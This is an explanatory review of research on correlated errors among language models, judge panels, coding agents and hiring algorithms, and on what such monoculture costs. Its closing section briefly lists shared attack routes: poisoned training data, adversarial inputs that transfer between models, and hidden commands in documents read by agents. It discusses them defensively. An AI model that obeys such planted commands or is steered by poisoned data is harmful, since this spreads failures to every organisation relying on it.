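where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number to a probability. Each model has one ability. Each question has its own d, which is higher for easier questions, and its own a, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers fitted these values to the leaderboard results, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and measured how far the remainders, called residuals, were correlated between models. They fitted separate values for each answer option, so the null model also allowed for tempting wrong answers.

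They applied this method to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. The measures from the two earlier studies, and a version of the new method that ignored question difficulty, all showed widespread excess correlation. Including difficulty greatly reduced it, and for some pairs the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Fitting a difficulty to each question makes the models' residuals roughly cancel, which pushes the correlations slightly below zero, so a slightly negative value does not mean that the models avoid one another's errors.

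Goel and colleagues had dismissed difficulty as a major cause of their trend because similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. That check does not answer the objection, because in the two-question example the models are independent on both the easy question and the hard one, and the correlation appears only when the two are combined.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues found a weakness in their own correction. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlation almost disappeared, although these models probably share training data and architecture. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forests appeared uncorrelated until the researchers added other kinds of model to the analysis.

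When a method estimates question difficulty from the models' own results, it can fail to detect that the models are alike. If ten identical models always give the same answers, either all of them or none of them get each question right. The method then classes every question as very easy or very hard, and attributes all of the agreement to difficulty. Results from other models reveal the similarity if those models succeed on questions that the first group gets wrong.

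The result also depends on which models are added. In the last step with the random forests, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same on every question. These models make the questions look more equal in difficulty than they are, so the method may attribute some real differences in difficulty to similarity among the forests.

A more flexible null model does not solve the problem, because Jo and colleagues prove that a rich enough one can explain any pattern of agreement. For two models, it is enough to sort the questions into four types: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each type, each model's chance of success is 0 or 1, so no correlation remains. With m models, at most 2ᵐ types are needed. They also prove that the average residual covariance between any two models approaches zero as a null model becomes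 flexible enough to match the data exactly. In their experiments, the residual correlations shrank towards zero as they gave the models more kinds of ability.

A good fit alone therefore cannot justify a null model. The analyst has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary. Jo and colleagues recommend using a varied set of models and questions, comparing several reasonable null models, and investigating any differences between the results.

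Jo and colleagues tried this by giving each model two kinds of ability instead of one. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that appeared to follow their contributors and families, and did not correspond to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They take this as evidence of some monoculture. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one that tracked accuracy. This fits independent models of varying skill, but it also fits a population so uniform that the method can't detect what its members share.

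### Votes and shared causes

The accuracy of a group's vote depends on the full correlation between its members' errors on the questions it will face, including the part due to difficulty. If ten reviewers all approve a bad contract, the company's loss is the same whether they erred because they share training data or because the clause was hard for everyone. Removing the effect of difficulty before calculating the effective number of agents would therefore overestimate that number. The test questions should also resemble real cases, since adding many easy ones changes the correlation.

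To tell whether shared models cause the correlation, we need to compare the results with how models in general perform on the same questions. Suppose models typically have a 90% chance of answering question A correctly and a 30% chance on question B, while one unusual model has a 50% chance on A and a 70% chance on B. The last column gives the correlation that remains after subtracting the typical chance of success on each question.

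| Two agents | Correlation across questions | Correlation after allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a typical model | 0.38 | 0 |
| Two copies of the unusual model | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| One copy of each | −0.13 | 0 |

Copies of the unusual model have almost uncorrelated errors, but they depart from the typical pattern in the same way, which is evidence of a common origin. Copies of the typical model also share an origin, but they show no excess correlation because they fail where most models fail. Excess correlation can therefore be evidence of a shared cause, but its absence does not rule one out.

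The differences between pairs of models in Kim and colleagues' regression are better evidence about shared causes than the average agreement of 42% or 60%. Hard questions and bad answer keys affect related and unrelated models alike, so they cannot easily explain why models with the same developer or architecture agree more.

Comparing models in pairs cannot detect an influence they all share, such as training on much the same web text. If every model learned the same false claim, a question about it would look hard. Comparing the models with people could help. If most people with relevant knowledge answer such a question correctly but nearly all models fail, the difficulty probably comes from how the models were made. Jo and colleagues point out that a human baseline also requires the analyst to choose which people to use.

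## Evidence that ensembles, judge panels and parallel programs share errors

Kohli measured how much accuracy a panel of judge models loses to shared errors by comparing the panel's accuracy with the accuracy that independent votes would have produced. A group's loss cannot be calculated from the correlation between its models' errors alone.

### How far judge panels fall short

The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, each judge decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judge chose the better of two responses, and a fixed answer key gave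 the correct choice. Kohli used 1,000 items from each task.

To predict the result of independent voting, Kohli sorted the items with human labels into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed. For each group and each correct label, Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each possible label. A simulation then drew each judge's vote separately at those rates and took the majority.

| Task | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Independent votes (predicted) | Shortfall (points) | Effective number of judges |
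|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 2.0 |

As judges become more accurate, the gap between the panel's actual error rate and the rate predicted for independent votes shrinks in percentage points but can grow as a ratio. On MNLI, the panel was wrong on 28% of items, nearly five times the 6% predicted for independent votes. On RewardBench, it was wrong on 7.3%, about fifteen times the predicted 0.5%.

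All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task except MNLI, where the panel led by only 0.2 points. But Kohli identified that judge from the answer key, which a real user would not have. The average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so using the whole panel instead of a randomly chosen judge would have improved accuracy by about 4.5 points on average.

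More elaborate ways of counting the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and, separately, inferring each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, but neither method recovered more than 11% of the shortfall on any task. Weights based on the correlations between judges recovered 21% on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

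Adding more judges also helped little. On MNLI, a panel of five was equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine, and Kohli found that removing any one of six of the nine judges made the panel slightly more accurate. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of a model were less correlated when they reasoned first. The results may differ because reasoning gives randomly sampled copies more chances to diverge, while Kohli ran the judges at a temperature of zero.

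### What counts as a shared error

Some of the panel's errors on MNLI are debatable. A third of the items came from those on which annotators disagreed most, and a judge counted as wrong even when it agreed with a large minority of them. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, 36 of which came from this high-disagreement third. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer to those 51 items.

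Ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. The figure was similar on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But human disagreement is only a rough guide to what is hard for language models, so the correlation that shuffling removed may reflect ordinary difficulty as well as shared flaws. This is the central problem in the dispute over null models. The shortfall measures how much the panel loses to correlated votes, whatever causes the correlation.

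Language models also share errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training.

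Spiro compares this correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research rather than from these questions. But even forecasters with no shared bias would have correlated errors on this measure, because each error is the gap between a forecast and the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes. Two forecasters give probabilities that average 65% when the answer will be yes and 35% when it will be no, and each varies around those averages independently of the other, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Both tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, so their errors have a correlation of 0.66. Their mean squared error would be 0.185, close to the 0.16 to 0.18 of the three models. Much of the 0.77 could therefore arise without any shared bias.

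Taking a plain average of three equally accurate models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the error variance. The standard formula counts the three as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while Spiro gives about 1.3. A different rule for combining forecasts might do better. In the example above, two independent forecasts on the same side of 50% are stronger evidence than one, so a good rule would push their average further from 50%.

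All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation leaves out this shared bias because it ignores each model's average error, but averaging their forecasts would keep most of the bias.

Spiro found weak evidence that the models had inherited their biases from people. Across five topics, the models' average errors closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release (r = 0.87). The evidence is weak because both sets of errors again depend on the same outcomes, and one topic had only 16 questions from that period. Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions open both before and after the release. Human forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' once Spiro allowed for their movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the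 one it estimated, so it does not rule out such influence.

### Copies and different models in a market

Prediction markets are meant to combine many independent beliefs into a price. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with ten agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B. The agents traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than on future events. Each question had one true and one false answer.

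Software priced each answer at exp(q/100), where q is the number of that answer's shares sold, divided by the sum of exp(q/100) for both answers. Each answer therefore started at 50 cents, and buying 100 shares of one raised its price to 73 cents. An agent saw the current prices and bought shares of an answer if its stated confidence in that answer exceeded the price.

The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Its accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and seeing the same prices may have contributed. But the errors of Llama copies that answered alone had a correlation of 0.59, so seeing the same prices can explain only a small part of the correlation.

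Begin and colleagues also compared four models of similar size from different developers, with every agent answering alone. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. By the standard formula, ten copies of one model count as 1.4 independent agents, and ten different models count as 2.2. Five copies of Llama and five of Qwen would count as about 1.9 at the correlations they measured. Begin and colleagues put this mixture at about 2.3, but they seem to have overlooked the pairs that share a model.

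Among different models, sharing a developer seems to matter less. In Kohli's panel, different models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than an average panel of the same size.

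### Whether preference training causes shared errors

Begin and colleagues conclude that preference training causes the monoculture in their market. Their main evidence is a comparison of versions of a model released after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
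| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

Each comparison starts from a fine-tuned model and adds the preference step, so it is good evidence that this step changed the correlation. A control model given the same amount of extra supervised training would make the evidence stronger, because further training of any kind might have had a similar effect.

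The larger problem is that every correlation in the table is between copies of one model. Copies become more correlated whenever a model answers more consistently, even if it becomes no more like other models. Begin and colleagues did not measure the correlation between different models, such as the Princeton and Tulu versions, before and after preference training. They would need that comparison to show that preference training makes different models fail together.

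Sampling temperature can produce the same change without any training. The correlation between copies of Llama was 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.54 at 1.0 and 0.21 at 1.5, although accuracy was also lower at 1.5. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation about as much as preference training did for Tulu. This fits the earlier account that preference training sharpens a model's distribution much as a lower temperature does.

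Greater consistency need not make the group's answer worse. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on seven questions out of ten and a 30% chance on the other three, and training moves these chances to 95% and 5%. The correlation between copies rises from 0.14 to 0.78, and the accuracy of one copy rises from 58% to 68%. A vote among a very large number of copies is right on the same seven questions before and after training, so the group's accuracy stays at 70% and one copy now does almost as well as the whole group.

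The large increase for the Princeton model may also be partly due to the model guessing less. Before preference training, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and copies that guess at random have uncorrelated errors. Begin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the Tulu results. They also measured a correlation of 0.36 for a base model, but they prompted it differently, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others.

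Preference training made copies of these models more consistent, which reduces the benefit of adding copies. The evidence here does not include a test of whether this training also makes different models share errors.

### One mistake in eighteen programs

Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the majority output is used. Knight and Leveson tested this method in 1986 by having 27 programmers from two universities each write a version of the Launch Interceptor Program, which uses radar points to decide whether to authorise a missile launch. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

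Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for a version in each of three programming languages, which made 69 attempts. They then ran the 48 programs that passed a 200-input screening test on a million random inputs, and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values differed from a reference program's.

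Twenty-seven programs never failed, but 429 inputs caused at least two of the others to fail. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such inputs would have been only 115.

The published counts fit a simple pattern in which eighteen programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and sixteen of them fail on no others. Two more programs fail together on a separate set of 10 inputs, and one fails only on inputs where no other program does. This pattern reproduces the 429 joint failures, the 121 pairs of programs with identical failures, and the voting results below, so almost all the joint failures seem to come from one mistake.

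Ron and colleagues found that the most common mistake was in a geometric test. Two of the program's fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. Suppose two points are 4 units apart and the third is half a unit directly above the midpoint between them. They fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25.

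The ratio of 429 to 115 depends heavily on one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. A program that fails this much often fails alongside others by chance, which raises the number expected under independence. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. The study's significance test also wrongly treats the 419 inputs as separate events, although one mistake explains them all. The share of programs that made this mistake, 18 of 48, is a clearer measure of how alike they were.

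Using different coding tools did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the failures were identical in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Shared training could explain this, but so could a difficult specification. A later analysis of the 1986 programs, summarised by Ron and colleagues, also traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in geometry, so people had made similar mistakes on the same task without sharing a language model. The failures were avoidable, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed screening ever failed.

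### What voting in threes adds

Ron and colleagues next formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 11,844 groups never failed. Much of the improvement does not come from diversity, although Ron and colleagues present the result as strong evidence for N-version programming with coding agents.

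The worst program contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program mean. If failures follow the pattern described above, the mean without it is 173 for single programs and 123 for groups of three. Voting then reduces failures by 29%, compared with 66% when the worst program is included. Voting is useful when the bad program can't be identified, but more testing might be cheaper. A program that fails on 1.05% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

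Most of the faultless groups also owed their success to having at least two members that never failed. These 10,296 groups would have been faultless whatever the third program did. Diversity could help only in the 7,000 groups with two or three imperfect programs. Of these, 1,548 (22%) never failed, because no two members failed on the same input. In the other 5,452, at least two members shared a mistake and outvoted any correct program.

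On the 419 inputs that trigger the common mistake, a randomly chosen program fails 37.5% of the time, and a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails 31% of the time. A larger vote would help more because fewer than half the programs made the mistake. The majority of all 48 would have been right on every input. By contrast, the majority of Kohli's full panel of judges was wrong on 28% of MNLI items.

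### Predicting shared failure from how models write

If developers could predict which models fail together, they could choose better groups of models. Tieman and Markou tested whether how models write on open-ended tasks predicts their shared errors on questions with right answers. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models (703 pairs) to each of the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had studied.

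To compare two responses, they measured how much shorter the texts become when a program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x and C(xy) is that of x followed by y, the normalised compression distance is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

Suppose two responses compress to 500 and 600 bytes. If they share no patterns, they compress to about 1,100 bytes together, and the distance is (1,100 − 500)/600 = 1. If they share enough patterns to compress to 900 bytes together, the distance is 0.67.

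This distance depends on both the frequency and the order of characters. To separate the two, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which changes only their order, and measured the distances again. For each request, they fitted a straight line that predicts a pair's original distance from its shuffled distance. Their final measure is the actual distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the requests. It is positive when two models' responses differ more in sequence than their character frequencies would suggest.

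The study measured shared failure on ten sets of questions, with each model answering every question five times. For each pair of models, the score is based on how often both give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. This share is then adjusted for chance, using the models' error rates and how often other models choose the same wrong answer. The adjustment allows for tempting wrong answers, but it does not fully remove the effect of differences in question difficulty.

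Tieman and Markou then calculated a partial rank correlation. They ranked the pairs of models on every measure, removed the part of each ranking that the controls could predict, and correlated what remained. The controls were the two models' average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and the semantic distance between their responses, measured with embeddings. The average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Pairs that differed more in their sequences tended to share fewer failures, and the correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions.

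The association is consistent but small, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the controls. It also depends on the choices made in the analysis:

- With only the two accuracy controls, the correlation was −0.148. The original compression distance, without the shuffling correction, had a correlation of +0.101, so more distant pairs shared slightly more failures.
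- With the accuracy gap as the only control, the correlation was −0.037.
- An adjustment that used raw accuracy instead of ranks gave −0.026.

Semantic distance had almost no association with shared failure (−0.019 after controlling for accuracy), probably because embeddings mainly capture what a response is about. Knowing whether two models compare time to a river or a thief does little to help predict whether both will misread a physics question. Tieman and Markou suggest that compression distance already contains any information about failure that semantic distance provides.

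Semantic distance and compression distance are closely related (rank correlation 0.79), which makes the results harder to interpret when one is used as a control for the other. Controlling for semantic distance strengthens the result for compression distance from −0.148 to −0.216, because it removes differences in writing that are almost unrelated to failure. When compression distance is the control, greater semantic distance goes with more shared failure (+0.160). But this control leaves only about 37% of the variation in semantic distance ranks, so the result is not good evidence that variety of meaning does harm.

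Models that write alike could make the same mistakes because they share a base model or were trained on text generated by the same third model. Tieman and Markou did not control for developer or architecture, both of which predicted shared errors in the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues. Compression distance might still help a buyer detect related models whose origins are secret. But if common ancestry is the cause, instructing two related models to write in different styles would increase the distance between them without making their errors more independent. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether groups of models chosen for large compression distances make fewer errors.

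## Shared failures across organisations and in live systems

An organisation can choose a varied panel of models for its own checks, but it usually can't control which models other organisations use. If ten employers screen applicants with the same model, all ten may reject the same person by mistake. The employers may also hire worse staff, even if the model is more accurate than the judgement it replaced.

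### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a vendor's ranking, which is the same for every customer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose a large pool contains one outstanding candidate. A firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time and far down the list otherwise. The vendor's ranking puts her first 70% of the time, second 12% of the time, and far down otherwise. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

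| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 42% | 39% |
| Firm uses the vendor | 49% | 41% |

Using the vendor is better for a firm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each then has a 41% chance of hiring her, down from 42% when both ranked candidates themselves. Neither firm hires her 16% of the time when they rank separately, compared with 18% when both use the vendor, because the vendor sometimes leaves her out of its top two. The firms would hire her most often, 88% of the time, if only one of them used the vendor, but the other would then gain by switching to it.

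Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Then, however good the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate vendor ranking that both firms would choose even though both would be better off if neither used it.

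This is a mathematical argument, and the losses in its worked examples are small. In one example with three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in another example with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the vendor's ranking is accurate enough, sharing it is better than ranking separately.

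### Measuring rejection by everyone

Applicants may care less about the average quality of hiring than about whether every employer rejects them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this kind of pattern outcome homogenisation and measure it with the ratio

share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates.

A failure can be a wrong prediction or a rejection. The ratio is the observed rate of shared failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent, so it is 1 when the two rates match. For example, if three employers each independently reject half of the same applicants, 12.5% of applicants are expected to be rejected by all three. If 25% are actually rejected by all three, the ratio is 2.

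The score's maximum depends on the failure rate. Three employers that use the same model and reject half their applicants score 4, because they all reject the same people. If they rejected only 10%, they would score 100, even though they would agree no more than before. Scores are therefore hard to compare between systems with different rejection rates or numbers of decision-makers.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise the score. They trained models for related tasks, such as predicting a person's employment and health insurance from census data, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though the two groups had almost identical error rates.

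The results for shared base models were mixed. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, image classifiers trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than those built on CLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of images and captions. The researchers suggest that this broader training kept the CLIP-based classifiers from learning quirks of the smaller dataset. Among classifiers built on a shared base model, those that left the base unchanged and trained only a final layer had the most homogeneous failures.

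Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated 60 résumés. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had picked applicants independently at random, and 75% if they had all used one model.

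So applicants had far more chances with different models than with a single shared model, but far fewer than if the choices had been independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 20% may have been candidates any sensible employer would reject.

### Rejections by one vendor's algorithms

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in records of 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The software used machine learning but not language models. It advised against 41.8% of applications, and the researchers count these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

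The software rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, with each made at the average rejection rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's own baseline uses each position's rejection rate, and the observed share of applicants rejected from every position was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

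Only a small part of this came from employers using the same algorithm. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. A more likely reason is that the algorithms used much of the same information. Twelve games were common to every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application a person made in that time.

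The correlated rejections are well measured, but their cause is less certain. The baseline does not account for some applicants being less suited to most of the jobs, just as the simpler null models do not account for some questions being harder. Such applicants could explain part of the excess even if employers judged them independently. The study did not test whether the games predicted performance at work, so its results don't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

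Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections closely matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race, gender and age. With so little variation in quality, repeated rejections would look nearly independent whatever screening method the companies used. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the excess in the pymetrics data. A better comparison would follow real applicants who applied to employers with different vendors.

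The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed with at least 52 of them. In a further simulation, people applied only for positions that shared another applicant with a position they had really applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

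Averages across employers also hid differences between groups. US regulators may investigate when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. The pymetrics data passed this test when the researchers pooled all positions, but when they examined each position separately, 10.6% fell significantly below the threshold for Black applicants.

### Why a fixed number of jobs matters

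A shared algorithm cannot increase the number of people without work if employers fill the same number of jobs with or without it. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) uses this assumption in a model with many firms and applicants. All firms want the best applicants but see only noisy estimates of their quality. The firms either share one estimate of each applicant or make separate ones, and applicants choose among the offers they receive.

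When the firms share an estimate, an applicant who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. With separate estimates, offers go to more applicants, but many of them have to accept a firm they like less. Applicants are better off on average with the shared estimate, if we measure welfare by how highly they rank the firm that hires them.

A shared estimate can harm strong applicants in a way the average does not show. When firms make separate estimates, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare enough, an applicant's best rating becomes a reliable sign of quality, and the firms together hire almost exactly the best people. When firms share an estimate, one error can leave a strong applicant without any job, so strong applicants are less likely to be hired at all, although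 they are more likely to get their first choice.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by matching 60 applicants to 30 firms with one job each. As predicted, applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. Submitting 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job when firms shared a model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore reduced the advantage of applying widely.

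Diversity helped firms less than the theory might suggest. Firms' results, measured against human ratings of the applicants, were worst when all firms used one randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. The latest models were more correlated than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, which apparently outweighed the loss of variety.

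*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the claim that monoculture excludes more people, on the grounds that the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and the algorithms rank candidates at random. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left without a job, whether the firms share an algorithm or use different ones. A shared algorithm leaves out the candidate it ranks last, while different algorithms can leave out a candidate they both rank second, because each firm may prefer someone else.

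Hedden and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to social groups. A single biased algorithm could exclude an entire group that some other algorithm would have accepted, but a mixture of algorithms can also exclude a group even if none of them ranks its members last. Which arrangement is riskier depends on how the algorithms are biased. They add that bias may be easier to detect when every outcome comes from one algorithm.

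Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of information a more convincing objection to monoculture. But firms might not need to use different algorithms to avoid this loss, because one shared system could combine the rankings of many algorithms and do at least as well as firms that use them separately. They are unsure whether this is practical. Kohli's judge panels suggest one obstacle, since combining models helps little when they make the same errors.

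The argument that assumes a fixed number of places works for hiring but not for every task. If ten banks use the same fraud detector and it misses a scam, all ten lose money and no other customer benefits. The number of errors that contract reviewers make isn't fixed either. For these tasks, the correlation between failures matters directly. Even in hiring, the number of people who get an interview is not fixed, which is why Kim and colleagues could find both more exclusion from interviews and better job matches in the same kind of market. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is often worth little to someone who does not get the job.

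### What more models cannot learn from the same data

A vendor might respond to these concerns by training a separate model for each customer on its existing data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this would reduce the chance that all the models misclassify the same case. That depends on whether the errors come from the data or from random choices during training.

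Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no member of that group. If that happens, nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants from unqualified ones, and all ten models trained on it may reject them. Training the models with different random seeds doesn't add the missing information. With 5,000 people, the chance that the group is missing falls to 0.7%.

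Cohen and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound on dataset size. In the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires more data than normal by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). This factor grows slowly as γ shrinks, but training more models cannot replace the missing data.

Dividing the data among models does not solve this particular problem either. If five models each learn from a separate 1,000 of the 5,000 people, the chance that all five lack an example of the group is 0.37⁵, again 0.7%. Suppose one example is enough for a model to learn to recognise the group, and the full dataset contains only one. All five models can then recognise the group if they share the data, but only one can if they divide it. Dividing the data can help with other kinds of error. Cohen and colleagues cite a result for two models in which it improves the worst-case guarantee on their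 average joint error.

Retraining on the same data works better when errors depend on the random seed. Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about a particular case. Let ρ be an upper limit on the chance that a model trained with the same seed on a different dataset would give a different prediction. If q is below one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that k models with fresh seeds are all wrong with a probability of at most

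(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, five models all fail at most 0.24% of the time on at least 90% of datasets. A single model fails 10% of the time on average.

A small ρ means that a model's predictions depend little on which dataset it was trained on, so its remaining errors come mostly from the seed. Training methods with this property need much more data, and Cohen and colleagues recommend using separate datasets instead when only a few models are needed. Their theorems concern models that sort cases into two classes. Cohen and colleagues leave models built from shared pretrained components to future work, so a company cannot use the bounds to estimate how much it would gain by fine-tuning one language model several times. But fine-tuning is unlikely to correct a gap in the base model's knowledge of the unusual group if the fine-tuning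 data also lack that group.

### Shared vulnerabilities

An attacker can make a rare shared failure common. Suppose a model mishandles one input in 100,000. Ten organisations that rely on it would seldom have trouble in normal use, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it to all ten repeatedly. The average correlation between errors on ordinary test questions is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

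Separate ownership does not prevent this kind of failure. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses a standard for checking software that requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations can meet all three requirements and still license the same model, with the same blind spots. Ghanem also lists several ways in which a weakness can spread:

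- Models trained on the same public data may all learn from the same maliciously altered files, even if different companies developed them.
- An input designed to mislead one model may also mislead others that descend from it or share its architecture.
- Agents that use the same tools and instructions may all be open to the same hidden command in a document, whichever model they run on.

Using a different vendor addresses only some of these. A conventional program that checks code against fixed rules would be less likely to miss the flaws that a language model misses, at least if its rules cover them.

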